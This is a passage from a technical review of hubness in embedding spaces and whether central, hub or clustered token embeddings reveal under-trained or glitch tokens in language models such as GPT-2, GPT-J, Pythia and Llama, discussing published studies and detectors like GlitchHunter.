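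Radovanović and colleagues conclude that hubs are outliers in the sense that they lie where points are unlikely to occur. Antihubs are outliers in the more familiar sense of being far from everything else. An outlier detector that looks for points with distant neighbours would find the antihubs and tend to miss the hubs.

### When hubs appear

The strength of hubness is more closely related to the data's intrinsic dimension than to the number of entries in each vector. The intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions needed to describe the surface that the points lie near, which may be far smaller than the number of entries if the entries depend on each other. Radovanović and colleagues examined 50 real data sets, including gene measurements and text, and found that skewness had a correlation of 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of entries. In one set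 of 2,000 handwritten digits with 216 measurements each, the intrinsic dimension was only about 8.5 and the skewness was 0.83. When they shuffled each measurement among the digits, which kept its distribution but broke its links to the other measurements, the skewness rose to 5.49.

Reducing the dimension with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, confirmed the pattern. Skewness stayed roughly constant until few dimensions were left, then fell sharply. The researchers took the drop to mark the point where the method starts to discard real information about distances.

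When data form several clusters, hubs tend to be near the cluster centres rather than the overall centroid. For the same handwritten digits, the correlation between k-occurrence and distance from the overall mean was −0.11, compared with −0.69 for distance from the nearest cluster mean. A hub in a clustered vocabulary may therefore be far from the centroid of all the tokens.

Whether hubs appear also depends on the distance measure. Cosine distance produced no hubs in the normal data, even in 100 dimensions, because it ignores length and the directions of normal vectors centred on the origin are spread evenly, so none is more central than another. The uniform data, with entries between 0 and 1, did have hubs under cosine distance, because its mean is away from the origin and some vectors are closer in direction to the mean than others. Token embeddings often have a mean away from the origin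 too, so a vocabulary can still have hubs under cosine distance.

### Is the cause dimension or density?

In *The Hubness Phenomenon: Fact or Artifact?* (2013), Low, Borgelt and colleagues challenged the emphasis on dimension. The paper argued, according to Salvy and colleagues, that the basic cause of hubs is a density gradient, a change in how densely points fill the space. A point has more potential neighbours on its denser side, so nearest-neighbour links tend to lead towards denser regions, where points are counted as neighbours more often. Boundaries have the same effect, because a point at the edge of a square can only have neighbours further in. In high dimensions almost every point is near a boundary, which would explain why even uniform data in a cube have hubs.

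The best evidence for this view is that hubs disappear when the density gradient does. Salvy and colleagues placed 20,000 points in 32 dimensions. Normally distributed points produced hubs near the centre, but points spread uniformly over a sphere, which has no edge and no denser region, produced none, so high dimension alone is not enough to produce hubs.

Hara and colleagues conclude that hubs need both a density gradient and many dimensions. They point out that on a line, a point can be the single nearest neighbour of at most two others, however uneven the density. The limit is 5 in a plane and 11 in three-dimensional space, and it grows exponentially with dimension.

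The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Radovanović and colleagues had already noted that hubs do not arise in settings without a centre, and discussed boundaries as the counterpart of centrality. Both accounts predict hubs in an embedding matrix, whose vectors are unevenly spread and high-dimensional.

### How hubness reduction works

Hubs make nearest-neighbour searches less useful, so researchers have developed ways to remove them. The simplest is centring, which *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs* (Suzuki, Hara and colleagues, 2013) proposed for similarities based on the dot product. The average dot product of a vector x with all the data is x · c, where c is the centroid, so vectors that extend far in the direction of c become hubs. These are often long vectors, whereas Euclidean hubs are close to the centroid. Subtracting c from every vector makes all these averages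 zero.

Centring does nothing for Euclidean distance, which stays the same when all points shift together. Hara and colleagues instead subtract each point's squared distance from the centroid:

new dissimilarity = ‖x − q‖² − ‖x − c‖² − ‖q − c‖²

By the expansion above, this equals −2(x − c) · (q − c), which averages zero over q for every x, so a central point loses its advantage. For 1,000 normal points in 1,000 dimensions, the correction cut the skewness of the 10-occurrence counts from 2.83 to 0.38. It worked poorly on a mixture of two groups, where a single centroid is the wrong reference. On a set of spoken letters, it raised skewness from 1.96 to 7.16. A second version, which uses the average of each point's nearest neighbours instead of the overall centroid, lowered skewness there to 0.88.

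Other methods rescale distances to make neighbour relations more mutual. One divides the distance between x and y by √(aₓaᵧ), where aₓ and aᵧ are their average distances to their own nearest neighbours. A hub is close to its neighbours, so its a is small, and dividing by it moves the hub further from other points. Mutual proximity treats two points as close only if each is close compared with the other's distances to the remaining points. *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces* (Feldbauer and Flexer, 2018) tested twelve methods on 50 data sets. The local version of Hara and colleagues' correction reduced hubness most, but not significantly more than mutual proximity or local rescaling. Centring reduced hubness compared with Euclidean distance, but not significantly compared with cosine distance.

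Salvy and colleagues measured hubness in 17 combinations of a data set and a trained image or audio model. On average, the most popular 1% of items appeared on neighbour lists 8.8 times as often as the average item, and 20% of items appeared on none. Scaling all vectors to length 1 lowered these figures only to 6.0 times and 12%, because the points were still unevenly spread over the sphere. Ten rounds of rescaling by average neighbour distance lowered them to 1.7 times and almost 0%.

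These corrections would be counterproductive in a search for untrained tokens. They remove a central point's advantage regardless of why it is central, so they could hide a token that is a hub because it was never trained.

### Hubs without training

Hubness alone cannot prove a lack of training, because hubs also appear in a newly initialised embedding matrix, where every token is equally untrained. The rows of such a matrix are typically random normal vectors, and whether a token is a hub or an antihub depends only on how close its vector happens to be to the centroid. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* uses the term "nuisance hubs" for hubs that arise solely from distance concentration, and some hubs in real vocabularies could be of this kind. The hubs that Salvy and colleagues found cannot be untrained entries, since a trained model computed each vector from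 an image or a recording.

An untrained token may not be a hub, for example if its input embedding keeps a large starting length. Even a vector that weight decay has shrunk to the origin has no advantage by cosine distance, because its direction is still random. Untrained tokens also share a fixed number of places on neighbour lists. With 50,000 tokens and k = 10, there are 500,000 places, so 500 untrained tokens at the centre can average at most 1,000 each, and 5,000 can average at most 100.

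It is also hard to say what k-occurrence is suspiciously large. Random vectors with the same number of entries are a poor baseline because their intrinsic dimension is usually higher than that of a trained matrix, so they may have more hubness. A point's distance from the centroid can be more informative than its k-occurrence. A hub that arises by chance is only slightly closer to the centroid than other points are, and a vector at a tenth of the typical distance would be almost impossible in high-dimensional normal data. However, trained embeddings vary more in length than normal data, and such a position shows only that something other than chance put the vector there.

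## Do untrained tokens sit near the centre of the embedding space?

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found the link between strange tokens and the centroid by accident, while looking for groups of related tokens among the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used k-means clustering, which assigns every token to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats until the clusters settle. Many clusters made sense. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token closest to its centre. Across runs, they kept finding the same few odd strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which rarely belonged to the cluster in question.

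Many of these tokens were among the closest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary. The researchers' first guess, that these tokens had the smallest norms in the vocabulary, was wrong.

Geometry explains why searching near cluster centres turned up the strange tokens. Suppose typical tokens are at distance R from the overall centroid, a cluster's centre is at distance a, and a strange token is at distance r. The cluster's members are then about √(R² − a²) from their own centre, while the strange token is about √(r² + a²) from it. The strange token is closer whenever a² is less than (R² − r²)/2. If r is small, this holds for every cluster centre within about 0.7R of the centroid. A loose cluster easily meets this condition because averaging many different vectors cancels most of their offsets. The strange tokens were still not members of these clusters, because they tended to gather in a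 few clusters of their own.

### The same tokens in three models

*SolidGoldMagikarp II*, a second post by Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), compared distances from the centroid in three models with the same 50,257 tokens. GPT2-small and GPT2-xl, the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2, have tied embeddings, while GPT-J's are untied.

| Distance from the centroid | GPT2-small | GPT2-xl | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
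| Closest printable token | " externalToEVA", 1.531 | "'re", 1.099 | " attRot", 0.062 |
| Mean of all tokens | 3.391 | 1.838 | 1.003 |
| Farthest readable token | "SPONSORED", 5.569 | "rawdownload", 3.340 | "gif", 1.226 |
| " TheNitrome" | 1.536 | 3.324 | 0.064 |
| Byte C1, which valid UTF-8 never contains | 1.535 | 3.327 | 0.063 |

The strange tokens are close to the centroid in GPT2-small and GPT-J, but among the farthest from it in GPT2-xl. The closest tokens in GPT2-xl are some of the most common words in English, such as " It" (distance 1.106), " That" and " There".

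Some of the unprintable entries in these lists are certainly untrained, because they represent bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8. They can be identified by token number, since GPT-2's vocabulary begins with the 256 byte values in a fixed order. All 13 of these bytes are among the 27 tokens closest to GPT-J's centroid. Six are among the 21 closest in GPT2-small, and two are among the 20 farthest in GPT2-xl. The reversal therefore affects tokens known to be untrained, as well as those that merely behave oddly.

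In GPT-J's list, the 28 tokens closest to the centroid, including all 13 bytes and " SolidGoldMagikarp", are between 0.0618 and 0.0642 from it. The distance then rises steadily, from 0.068 for " davidjl" to 0.145 for "reportprint", the fiftieth closest. One plausible explanation is that the first 28 never appeared in training and the others appeared a few times.

The radius formula, √(r² + R²), predicts which of these tokens are hubs. With the mean distance as R, a strange token in GPT2-small is about 3.7 from a typical token, while two typical tokens are about 4.8 apart. In GPT-J, the figures are 1.0 and 1.4. The strange tokens should therefore be hubs in both models. In GPT2-xl, a strange token is about 3.8 from a typical token, while two typical tokens are about 2.6 apart, so the strange tokens should appear on few nearest-neighbour lists other than each other's. The hubs in GPT2-xl should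 be words like " It", which is about 2.1 from a typical token.

These predictions are about straight-line distance. Rumbelow and Watkins looked at nearest neighbours by cosine distance and found that the anomalous tokens seemed close to almost everything, but they did not count k-occurrences.

### Strange tokens that are not central

Rumbelow and Watkins labelled tokens "anomalous" based on how GPT-3 and ChatGPT behaved. They asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, which narrowed the candidates to a few thousand, and then had ChatGPT repeat those in lists of 50. ChatGPT still had trouble with 374 tokens, of which they judged 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were mostly word fragments, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". GPT-3's embeddings were not public, so the researchers could only measure the geometry of these tokens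 in GPT-2 and GPT-J.

Even in GPT2-small, centroid distance misses some of the weird tokens. Four of the 20 tokens farthest from the centroid are on the researchers' own list of weird tokens: "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity", "natureconservancy" and "isSpecialOrderable". Some very common tokens, such as "advertisement", are about as far from the centroid as anomalous tokens are.

Two tokens named after Bitcoin developers show that strange behaviour is only loosely connected to closeness to the centroid. The token " petertodd", which drew some of the strangest answers from GPT-3, is the 74th closest to the centroid in GPT-J but at an average distance in both GPT-2 models. The token " gmaxwell", which caused milder problems, is 3.26 from the centroid in GPT2-small, close to the median. The position of " petertodd" in GPT-J does not show where the token was in GPT-3, so it cannot be used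 to explain the token's stranger behaviour there.

### Repeating the tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins also tested whether the three models could copy anomalous tokens. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt showed three strings being repeated ("Turntable", " expectation" and "215") and then gave the test string for the model to repeat.

| Strings repeated correctly | GPT2-small | GPT2-xl | GPT-J |
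|---|---|---|---|
| 85 anomalous tokens | 18 (21%) | 43 (51%) | 17 (20%) |
| 100 random English words | 82 | 98 | 100 |
| 100 nonsense strings | 89 | 94 | 100 |

All three models copied nonsense strings well but did much worse on the anomalous tokens. GPT2-xl did best, even though GPT-J is much larger. GPT2-xl is also the model in which these tokens are far from the centroid, so Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that closeness to the centroid might hinder repetition.

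Three models are too few to support that. GPT2-small failed on 18% of ordinary words, so GPT2-xl may have done better than it because it is larger and more capable in general. Unlike both, GPT-J has untied embeddings. A commenter on the post thought this would make rare tokens harder to repeat, presumably because an untied model has to learn separately how to read a token and how to write it. A better test would be whether the more central tokens within one model fail more often. Rumbelow and Watkins planned to explore this correlation, but their results give only the totals.

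### Initialisation or drift?

From the start, Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the anomalous tokens had played very little part in training, but they admitted they had no good argument for why this would put them near the centroid. In the second post, they proposed that such tokens stay close to their random starting values, and that differences in initialisation might explain the differences between models. They later considered this idea ruled out, because anomalous tokens occur at all distances from the centroid and tend to be far from it in GPT2-xl.

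Those observations count against centroid distance as a detector, but they do not rule out missing training as the cause. The anomalous tokens were chosen for how GPT-3 and ChatGPT responded to them, so some may have had enough training in GPT-2. The update rules also show that an untrained token need not be near the centre.

The idea that these tokens barely moved during training is more plausible for GPT-J than for GPT-2. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so even tokens that never appear in the training data receive updates through the output layer.

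GPT2-small and GPT2-xl also learned from the same text with the same tokenizer, so each token was equally frequent in both training sets. Yet the untrained tokens ended up on opposite sides of the distribution. The cause must be another difference between the models, such as their size, initialisation or training settings. The drift under Adam can leave absent tokens near the centroid or well beyond it, so it could produce both patterns, but this remains a conjecture. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, would show when the positions diverge, and Rumbelow and Watkins recommended looking at them.

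Distances from the centroid alone do not show whether GPT-J's untrained tokens are also near the origin. If weight decay shrank their vectors to the origin, a distance of 0.06 means that the centroid is only 0.06 from the origin. The same tokens should then have the smallest norms, an idea that Rumbelow and Watkins rejected. If their rejection applies to GPT-J, all its embeddings must share an offset that moves the untrained tokens and the centroid away from the origin together.

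### Could a central token be impossible to say?

Closeness to the centroid suggested an explanation for why models could not say these tokens. Soon after the first post, another forum user conjectured that "unspeakable" tokens lie inside the convex hull of the other tokens' embeddings. An interior token can never get the top score, whatever the hidden state. Suppose its vector x is a weighted average of other vectors:

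x = Σ aᵢuᵢ, with every aᵢ positive and Σ aᵢ = 1

Its score for a hidden state h is then the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores:

x · h = Σ aᵢ(uᵢ · h) ≤ the largest uᵢ · h

The two sides are equal only if all the tokens in the average have the same score. Otherwise, at least one of them scores higher than x. A model that always picks the most likely token will therefore never write x, and the probability of x cannot exceed one half.

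Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, had already proved this bound and looked for its effects in small language models. They trained two kinds of recurrent network on about two million words of Wikipedia, with 50, 100 or 200 dimensions, and used an approximate method to find interior words. For each model, they compared the 500 interior words that reached the highest probabilities anywhere in the training text with the top 500 other words. In the weaker kind of network with 50 dimensions, the interior words peaked at 0.004% on average and the others at 44%. In the stronger kind with 200 dimensions, the average peaks were 40% and 97%, so the effect weakened considerably as the models improved and gained dimensions.

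Interior words often had small norms, but this did not fully explain their low peak probabilities. Among words with similarly small norms in one 100-dimensional model, peak probability averaged 1.4% for interior words and 4.1% for the others.

### The random-direction test

Unable to compute the convex hull of GPT-J's embeddings, the forum user drew 3 million random directions in the 4,096-dimensional embedding space and recorded which token had the highest dot product with each. A token inside the hull can never have the highest dot product. In total, 510 tokens (1% of the vocabulary) never had it, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 85 of the 133 weird tokens (64%). In a control run with 50,257 random vectors, every vector had the highest dot product at least 16 times.

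This result is much weaker evidence for the conjecture than it looks. The first 93 tokens in the vocabulary are ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks, which any working model must be able to write, yet 72 of them never won either. The test also seems to have used GPT-J's input embeddings, since frequent winners such as "gif" and "kids" are among the tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins found farthest from the centroid. In an untied model, the input embeddings play no part in scoring possible next tokens.

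A central token can also fail to come first in any random trial without being interior to the hull. Suppose 50,257 vectors point in random directions from their centroid, each at a distance of 1, in 4,096 dimensions. Along any direction, their positions have a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, and the furthest vector is at about 0.066. A token only 0.063 from the centroid is at 0.063 along its own direction, and only one or two others are likely to be further along. Tilting the direction slightly away from those would put the token first, so it is a corner of the hull. Along a random direction, however, its position has a standard deviation of only 0.001. To come first, it would need a deviation more than 60 times that size, which would never occur in 3 million trials. This problem could not show up in the control run because the vectors there all had nearly the same length.

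### Exact searches for unreachable tokens

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test for whether any hidden state can give a token the top score. Their program first tries the token's own output embedding as the hidden state. If another token scores higher, the program reflects the hidden state across the boundary where the two scores are equal and tries again, up to 2,500 times. If that fails, it uses linear programming, which either finds a suitable hidden state or proves that none exists within realistic limits.

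They found no unreachable tokens in seven language models, including the smallest GPT-2, and the search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. They did find some in 13 of 143 translation models, all from one collection with 512-dimensional embeddings. These tokens were infrequent, mostly single characters and noise, along with a few fragments such as "erecti". *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied their code to two more language models and found no unreachable tokens.

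The GPT2-small result contradicts the conjecture in a model where the strange tokens are central. A later forum analysis reported unreachable tokens in GPT-2, but its author then acknowledged a bug and expected the true number to be lower. Another forum user reported that some prompts filled with copies of " SolidGoldMagikarp" made GPT-2 predict the token with a probability above 99%, which would be impossible for an interior token. In GPT2-xl, "rawdownload" cannot be interior either, because it is the token farthest from the centroid, and the farthest point is always a corner of the hull.

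A model can have far more tokens than dimensions without any token being unreachable. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that two dimensions are enough for a model to identify the most likely next token correctly. *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* derives bounds showing that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. Whether a token is reachable depends on how training arranges the vectors. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes how to identify unreachable tokens from a model's outputs, so outsiders can check for them even in some models whose weights are private.

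A token can also be reachable in principle but very hard for a model to output. The exact test allows almost any hidden state, including ones that a real model's layers have not learned to compute. Grivas and colleagues suggest that the hidden states some tokens require may be hard to find through training. An untrained token is an extreme case, because no training example ever rewarded the model for producing the hidden state it requires.

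### Which side to search

Distance from the centroid would have worked well for finding under-trained tokens in GPT-J, where the 50 closest tokens all look like leftovers or unusable bytes. In GPT2-xl, the same search would have returned the common tokens "'re" and " It". A token can be worth investigating if it is unusually close to the centroid or unusually far from it, but distance alone doesn't show which to expect for under-trained tokens in a new model.

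Tokens known to be untrained can supply that information. The byte C1 and " TheNitrome" are at almost the same distance from the centroid in each of the three models, whether that distance is small or large. Two vectors can be equally far from the centroid without being close to each other, so the next step is to measure each token's distance from the known untrained tokens instead.

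## Are the hubs and clusters in a vocabulary made of untrained tokens?

Searching for untrained tokens by their distance from known ones requires knowing some already. Hubs and clusters can be found without known examples, because they depend only on how the vectors lie relative to each other. If training leaves tokens absent from the training data in an unusual place, they might be hubs or form their own cluster.

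In *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni looked for hubs in five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters (Pythia, OLMo, OPT, Mistral and Llama 3). They took 50,000 random 20-word contexts from each of three collections, WikiText-103, Bookcorpus and Pile10k, the last of which is a small sample of Pythia's training data. They set k to 10 and defined a hub as any item with a k-occurrence of at least 100. They compared contexts with tokens, contexts with contexts, and tokens with tokens, and found different hubs in each comparison.

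### Prediction hubs are frequent tokens

A model compares contexts with tokens when it predicts the next token. The distance between context x and token y is 1 − p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability of y after x, so the ten nearest neighbours of a context are its ten most likely next tokens.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that these distances do not concentrate as the number of dimensions grows. Concentration requires the variance of the distances to become negligible compared with the square of their mean. In a vocabulary of V tokens, the probabilities in each context sum to 1, so

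mean distance = 1 − 1/V

variance = average over contexts of (1/V) Σ (p(y|x) − 1/V)², summed over all tokens y

Neither expression contains the number of dimensions. With a fixed vocabulary, the variance can vanish only if the model comes to give every token the same probability in every context, and training makes the probabilities more unequal. Most distances are still close to 1, because most tokens are implausible in any given context. But a few tokens are much more likely than the rest, which makes them the context's closest neighbours. The theorem rules out distance concentration as a cause of hubs, but hubs could still arise in other ways.

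All five models had about 500 hubs on each collection, and the skewness of the k-occurrence counts was always above 40. In Pythia's predictions on Pile10k, 540 hubs filled about 65% of the places on the neighbour lists. The biggest hubs were the line break, the comma, "and", "the" and "in". The rank correlation between a hub's k-occurrence and its frequency in the collection was at least 0.63 for every model and collection.

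The hubs also vary with the text. For Pythia on Pile10k, the correlation was 0.71 with token frequencies from Pile10k but only 0.25 with frequencies from Bookcorpus. Nielsen and colleagues also used training counts for two models and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.70 for Pythia and 0.61 to 0.66 for OLMo. Predictions of hubs were more accurate than other predictions in every case. On Pile10k, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was not.

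Prediction hubs therefore tend to be well-trained tokens. A token absent from the training data is very unlikely to become one, since training only lowers its score. Some prediction hubs have a count of zero in the test text even though they were trained. For example, Bookcorpus is entirely in lower case, so "The" never occurs in it, although models often predict it.

### Hubs among contexts

For the second comparison, the researchers measured Euclidean distances between the contexts' final hidden states. These distances did concentrate somewhat. In Pythia, all distances between Bookcorpus contexts were above 15, and only two were below 20. Hubs appeared in every model, from 41 in OLMo to 404 in Pythia on Pile10k, and they had little in common with the contexts near them. For example, one Pythia hub, a passage of academic citations about packing problems, was among the ten nearest neighbours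 of a passage about a former communication student in Rio.

These hubs cannot be untrained entries, because the model computes hidden states from the text instead of storing them. Training also made the hubs more common. On Pile10k, Pythia had none after 512 steps and 484 after 64,000 steps.

### Hubs among tokens

Only the third comparison, between the tokens' output embeddings, could reveal untrained entries. The table gives results for Euclidean distance before and after scaling every vector to length 1, which leaves only differences in direction.

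| Model | Hubs | Highest k-occurrence | Hubs after scaling | Highest after scaling | Top hubs before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 219 | 7,010 | 213 | 480 | Line breaks combined with long runs of spaces |
| OLMo | 182 | 16,758 | 2 | 153 | "remn", "glimp", "supernat", "taxp", "careg" |
| OPT | 121 | 49,567 | 131 | 17,868 | Padding and mask markers, control characters, "madeupword0000" |
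| Mistral | 92 | 15,492 | 42 | 5,908 | Russian month names and unusual symbols |
| Llama 3 | 154 | 75,630 | 157 | 9,633 | Runs of block characters, code punctuation with carriage returns |

Nielsen and colleagues describe most of these hubs as junk. OLMo's hubs instead look like leftovers from byte-pair encoding, such as "taxp" from "taxpayer", "glimp" from "glimpse" and "careg" from "caregiver". Only two of OLMo's hubs remain after scaling, so they depend almost entirely on vector length. In Pythia, hubs based on direction appeared late in training. There were none after 16,000 steps, 8 after 64,000 and 213 when training ended at 143,000. This timing would fit rare tokens drifting slowly in a shared direction, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

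Most of Pythia's hubs never occur in Pile10k, but among the hubs, k-occurrence had little relation to frequency. With unscaled vectors, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.05 across the models and collections. Two of the three correlations for Llama 3 could not be calculated because all the hubs had the same count.

These findings are compatible because the correlations cover only hubs. They measure whether bigger hubs are rarer than smaller ones, and if most hubs have a count of zero, their frequencies hardly differ. Hubs could still differ greatly in frequency from the rest of the vocabulary, which the correlations do not measure.

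A list of hubs may therefore be a good place to look for under-trained tokens, but a token with a k-occurrence of 7,000 need not have had less training than one with 200. Suppose a hundred tokens absent from the training data have nearly identical vectors near the centre. Each neighbour list has only ten places, and the few absent tokens that lie slightly closer to the other tokens fill most of those places. The hundred tokens then have very different k-occurrences even though their exposure is the same.

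A count of zero in the test text is also weak evidence that a token is untrained. Mistral's top hubs include the Russian words for September, October and February, in the form used in dates. These are ordinary words in Russian, but the test collections are mainly English. A token missing from Pile10k could still occur many times in the full training data.

### Do the hubs match known under-trained tokens?

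Several of the under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo published as examples overlap with these hubs. Their behavioural test confirmed " taxp" as under-trained in Pythia and in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer OLMo uses. It also confirmed "medscimonit" in a later version of OLMo, and "imonit", apparently a fragment of that token, is one of the two hubs that remained in OLMo after scaling. One of Llama 3's top hubs after scaling, "џN", is part of the confirmed token "ЎыџNЎыџN".

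In Mistral, the match with under-trained tokens is closer for hubs based on direction. Four of its top five hubs after scaling are punctuation sequences ending in a carriage return, which Land and Bartolo name as the main source of under-trained tokens in Mistral models. The fifth is a character from the Limbu script of Nepal and India, and Land and Bartolo also list a Limbu character among the most under-trained tokens. The Russian month names were top hubs only before scaling. We would expect this pattern if untrained output embeddings share a direction but vary in length, although five tokens are too few to establish it.

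Pythia's hubs are harder to interpret. In the tokenizer that Pythia shares with OLMo, Land and Bartolo found over 200 tokens made of spaces and line breaks that the tokenizer never produces from text, because other tokens for multiple spaces take precedence. Pythia has a similar number of hubs, 219, and its top hubs are tokens of this kind. But OLMo's training counts show that many of these tokens occurred in its training data, partly because the tokenizer software had changed, so a token that the current tokenizer cannot produce may still have been trained.

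These matches support using hubs as candidates for under-trained tokens, but they do not give a precision or recall. Measuring these would require checking all the hubs and the under-trained tokens that are not hubs.

### Short input embeddings as hubs

Nielsen and colleagues measured output embeddings. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, found a similar effect among input embeddings while studying estimates of intrinsic dimension. These estimates compare a token's distances to its nearest few neighbours, and they are high when the distances are nearly equal.

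In many dimensions, a very short vector, which lies near the origin, can be closer to most tokens than they are to each other. When this happens, the nearest neighbours of most tokens are short vectors, which makes the short vectors hubs. Because these neighbours are all at about the same distance from a given token, the estimated dimension is too high.

Quemy used the estimate to test which vectors act as hubs. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the estimate was 27 for the full vocabulary. Removing the shortest tenth of the vectors lowered it to 10, while removing a random tenth raised it to 29. Putting back a random quarter of the short vectors brought it back up to 26.

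This model's embedding matrix also has 27 padding rows, which do not correspond to any token and so cannot have occurred in the training text. Removing only these rows left the estimate at 27. Removing the shortest tenth of the vectors but keeping the padding rows lowered it only to 26. A few vectors that are certainly untrained are therefore enough to produce the effect, but other short vectors also produce it without them.

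It is less clear whether those other vectors are untrained. In two Pythia models, the shortest tenth of the vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02 to their starting values, and had changed direction as much as the rest. Weight decay alone would not have changed their direction, so most of them must have received gradient updates. But removing only the shortest 1%, about 500 vectors, cut the estimate from 27 to 11, so the main hubs are probably among those. The average for the shortest tenth covers about 5,000 vectors and could hide a few hundred that received no updates.

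Quemy also compared short vectors with tokens that Land and Bartolo's behavioural test had confirmed as under-trained. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, all 36 confirmed tokens were in the shortest tenth, but the candidates for that test had been chosen by vector length. GPT-2 gives a fairer comparison because its candidates were chosen by vector direction. In that model, 50 of 97 confirmed tokens were in the shortest tenth, about five times as many as expected by chance. But removing GPT-2's short vectors barely changed its estimated dimension, so they do not seem to be important hubs.

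No published study seems to rank a whole vocabulary by k-occurrence and compare the ranking with training counts, although a limited search could have missed one. Quemy comes closest, but uses vector length instead of k-occurrence and takes token counts from WikiText-103 instead of the training data. Researchers could run this test on Pythia and OLMo, whose training data are public. The test should include tokens that are not hubs and check whether k-occurrence adds information beyond vector length and distance from the centroid, which are easier to compute.

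### How GlitchHunter searches for clusters

Tokens in a cluster are close to each other, but not necessarily to other tokens. The input embeddings of absent tokens could cluster near the origin if weight decay shrinks them, and their output embeddings could cluster along the direction they share. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, report that glitch tokens also cluster. Their main evidence is a map of a Llama 2 model's embeddings made with UMAP, in which most glitch tokens appeared in the same areas. UMAP flattens the vectors onto a plane while trying to keep near neighbours together.

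They used this pattern to build a detector called GlitchHunter, which works in four steps:

1. It builds a graph in which each token is a node. A link joins two tokens if either is among the other's 50 nearest neighbours. The weight of a link is exp(−max(0, d − ρ)/σ), where d is the distance between the tokens and ρ is the distance from the token to its nearest neighbour. The value of σ is set for each token so that the weights to its 50 neighbours add up to log₂ 50, or about 5.6. This makes the weights comparable in crowded and sparse regions.
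2. The Leiden algorithm divides the graph into clusters whose members have stronger links to each other than to the rest of the graph. A resolution setting of 75 produces many small clusters.
3. GlitchHunter prompts the model with a random 5% of the tokens in each cluster. If the sample contains a glitch token, it keeps the whole cluster. Otherwise, it discards the cluster.
4. It builds a new graph from the remaining tokens and repeats the process until no more tokens drop out. It then reports the tokens that are left.

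In the paper's text, a cluster is kept only if its share of glitch tokens exceeds a threshold, but the published pseudocode also keeps clusters whose share equals the threshold. The experiments used a threshold of zero, so the pseudocode would keep every cluster.

Li and colleagues tested GlitchHunter on eight models. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length. On average, GlitchHunter had 99.44% precision and 63.20% recall, and it used about 27% of the text needed to test every token.

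GlitchHunter also tests the model's behaviour, so its precision does not measure how well geometry alone separates glitch tokens. Precision was exactly 100% in seven of the eight models. This would be surprising if many of the reported tokens had never been tested, so the repeated sampling probably tested a large share of them directly.

A simpler baseline is more informative about geometry because it used only the embeddings and no prompting. It divided them into 50 clusters with k-means and flagged the tokens in the cluster nearest the centre of the embedding space as glitch tokens. Its average precision was 30%, compared with 3% for random selection, and its recall was 24%. Glitch tokens are therefore more common in that cluster than in the vocabulary as a whole, but most of them are outside it.

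Two of the baseline results are puzzling. In GPT2-xl, the cluster nearest the centre contained 41% of the glitch tokens, although Rumbelow and Watkins had found anomalous tokens among those farthest from that model's centroid. The two papers may define the centre or the glitch tokens differently. The random baseline selected half of each vocabulary, so it should have found about half of the glitch tokens, but its reported recall was 39%. This casts some doubt on the other recall figures.

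### Criticism of the clustering assumption

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue in *GlitchMiner* that detectors based on a fixed pattern, such as clustering, adapt poorly to new models and can miss glitch tokens that do not fit the pattern. They compared three detectors on ten models by counting the glitch tokens among each detector's first 1,000 picks. On average, GlitchHunter found 40.9, Land and Bartolo's method found 553.9, and their own GlitchMiner, which searches for tokens that make the model's predictions uncertain, found 612.0.

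That is a large gap, but it may mostly reflect how GlitchHunter works. Llama 3.1, one of the ten models, has about 128,000 tokens, so sampling 5% of each cluster takes about 6,400 tests in the first round. If Wu and colleagues counted these tests as picks, the comparison ended before GlitchHunter had discarded any clusters. The results would then show that GlitchHunter starts slowly, which matters in practice, but not that glitch tokens fail to cluster. GlitchMiner also relies partly on the embedding geometry, because it searches among a token's 32 nearest neighbours.

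The pattern can also differ inside the model. *GlitchProber* (2024) reports that ordinary tokens produced tightly grouped activations in Llama 2's feed-forward layers, while glitch tokens produced scattered ones.

Even if glitch tokens form clusters, the clusters need not consist of untrained tokens. The glitch tokens that Li and colleagues identified make up more than 2% of the text in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. They include "hierarchy", which GPT-3.5 misspelled. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 have the same tokenizer and, according to the paper, the same training data, but they share only about a third of their glitch tokens. Missing training data cannot explain why a token is a glitch token in only one of them.

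## How well do vector length and distance from a known unused token predict training exposure?

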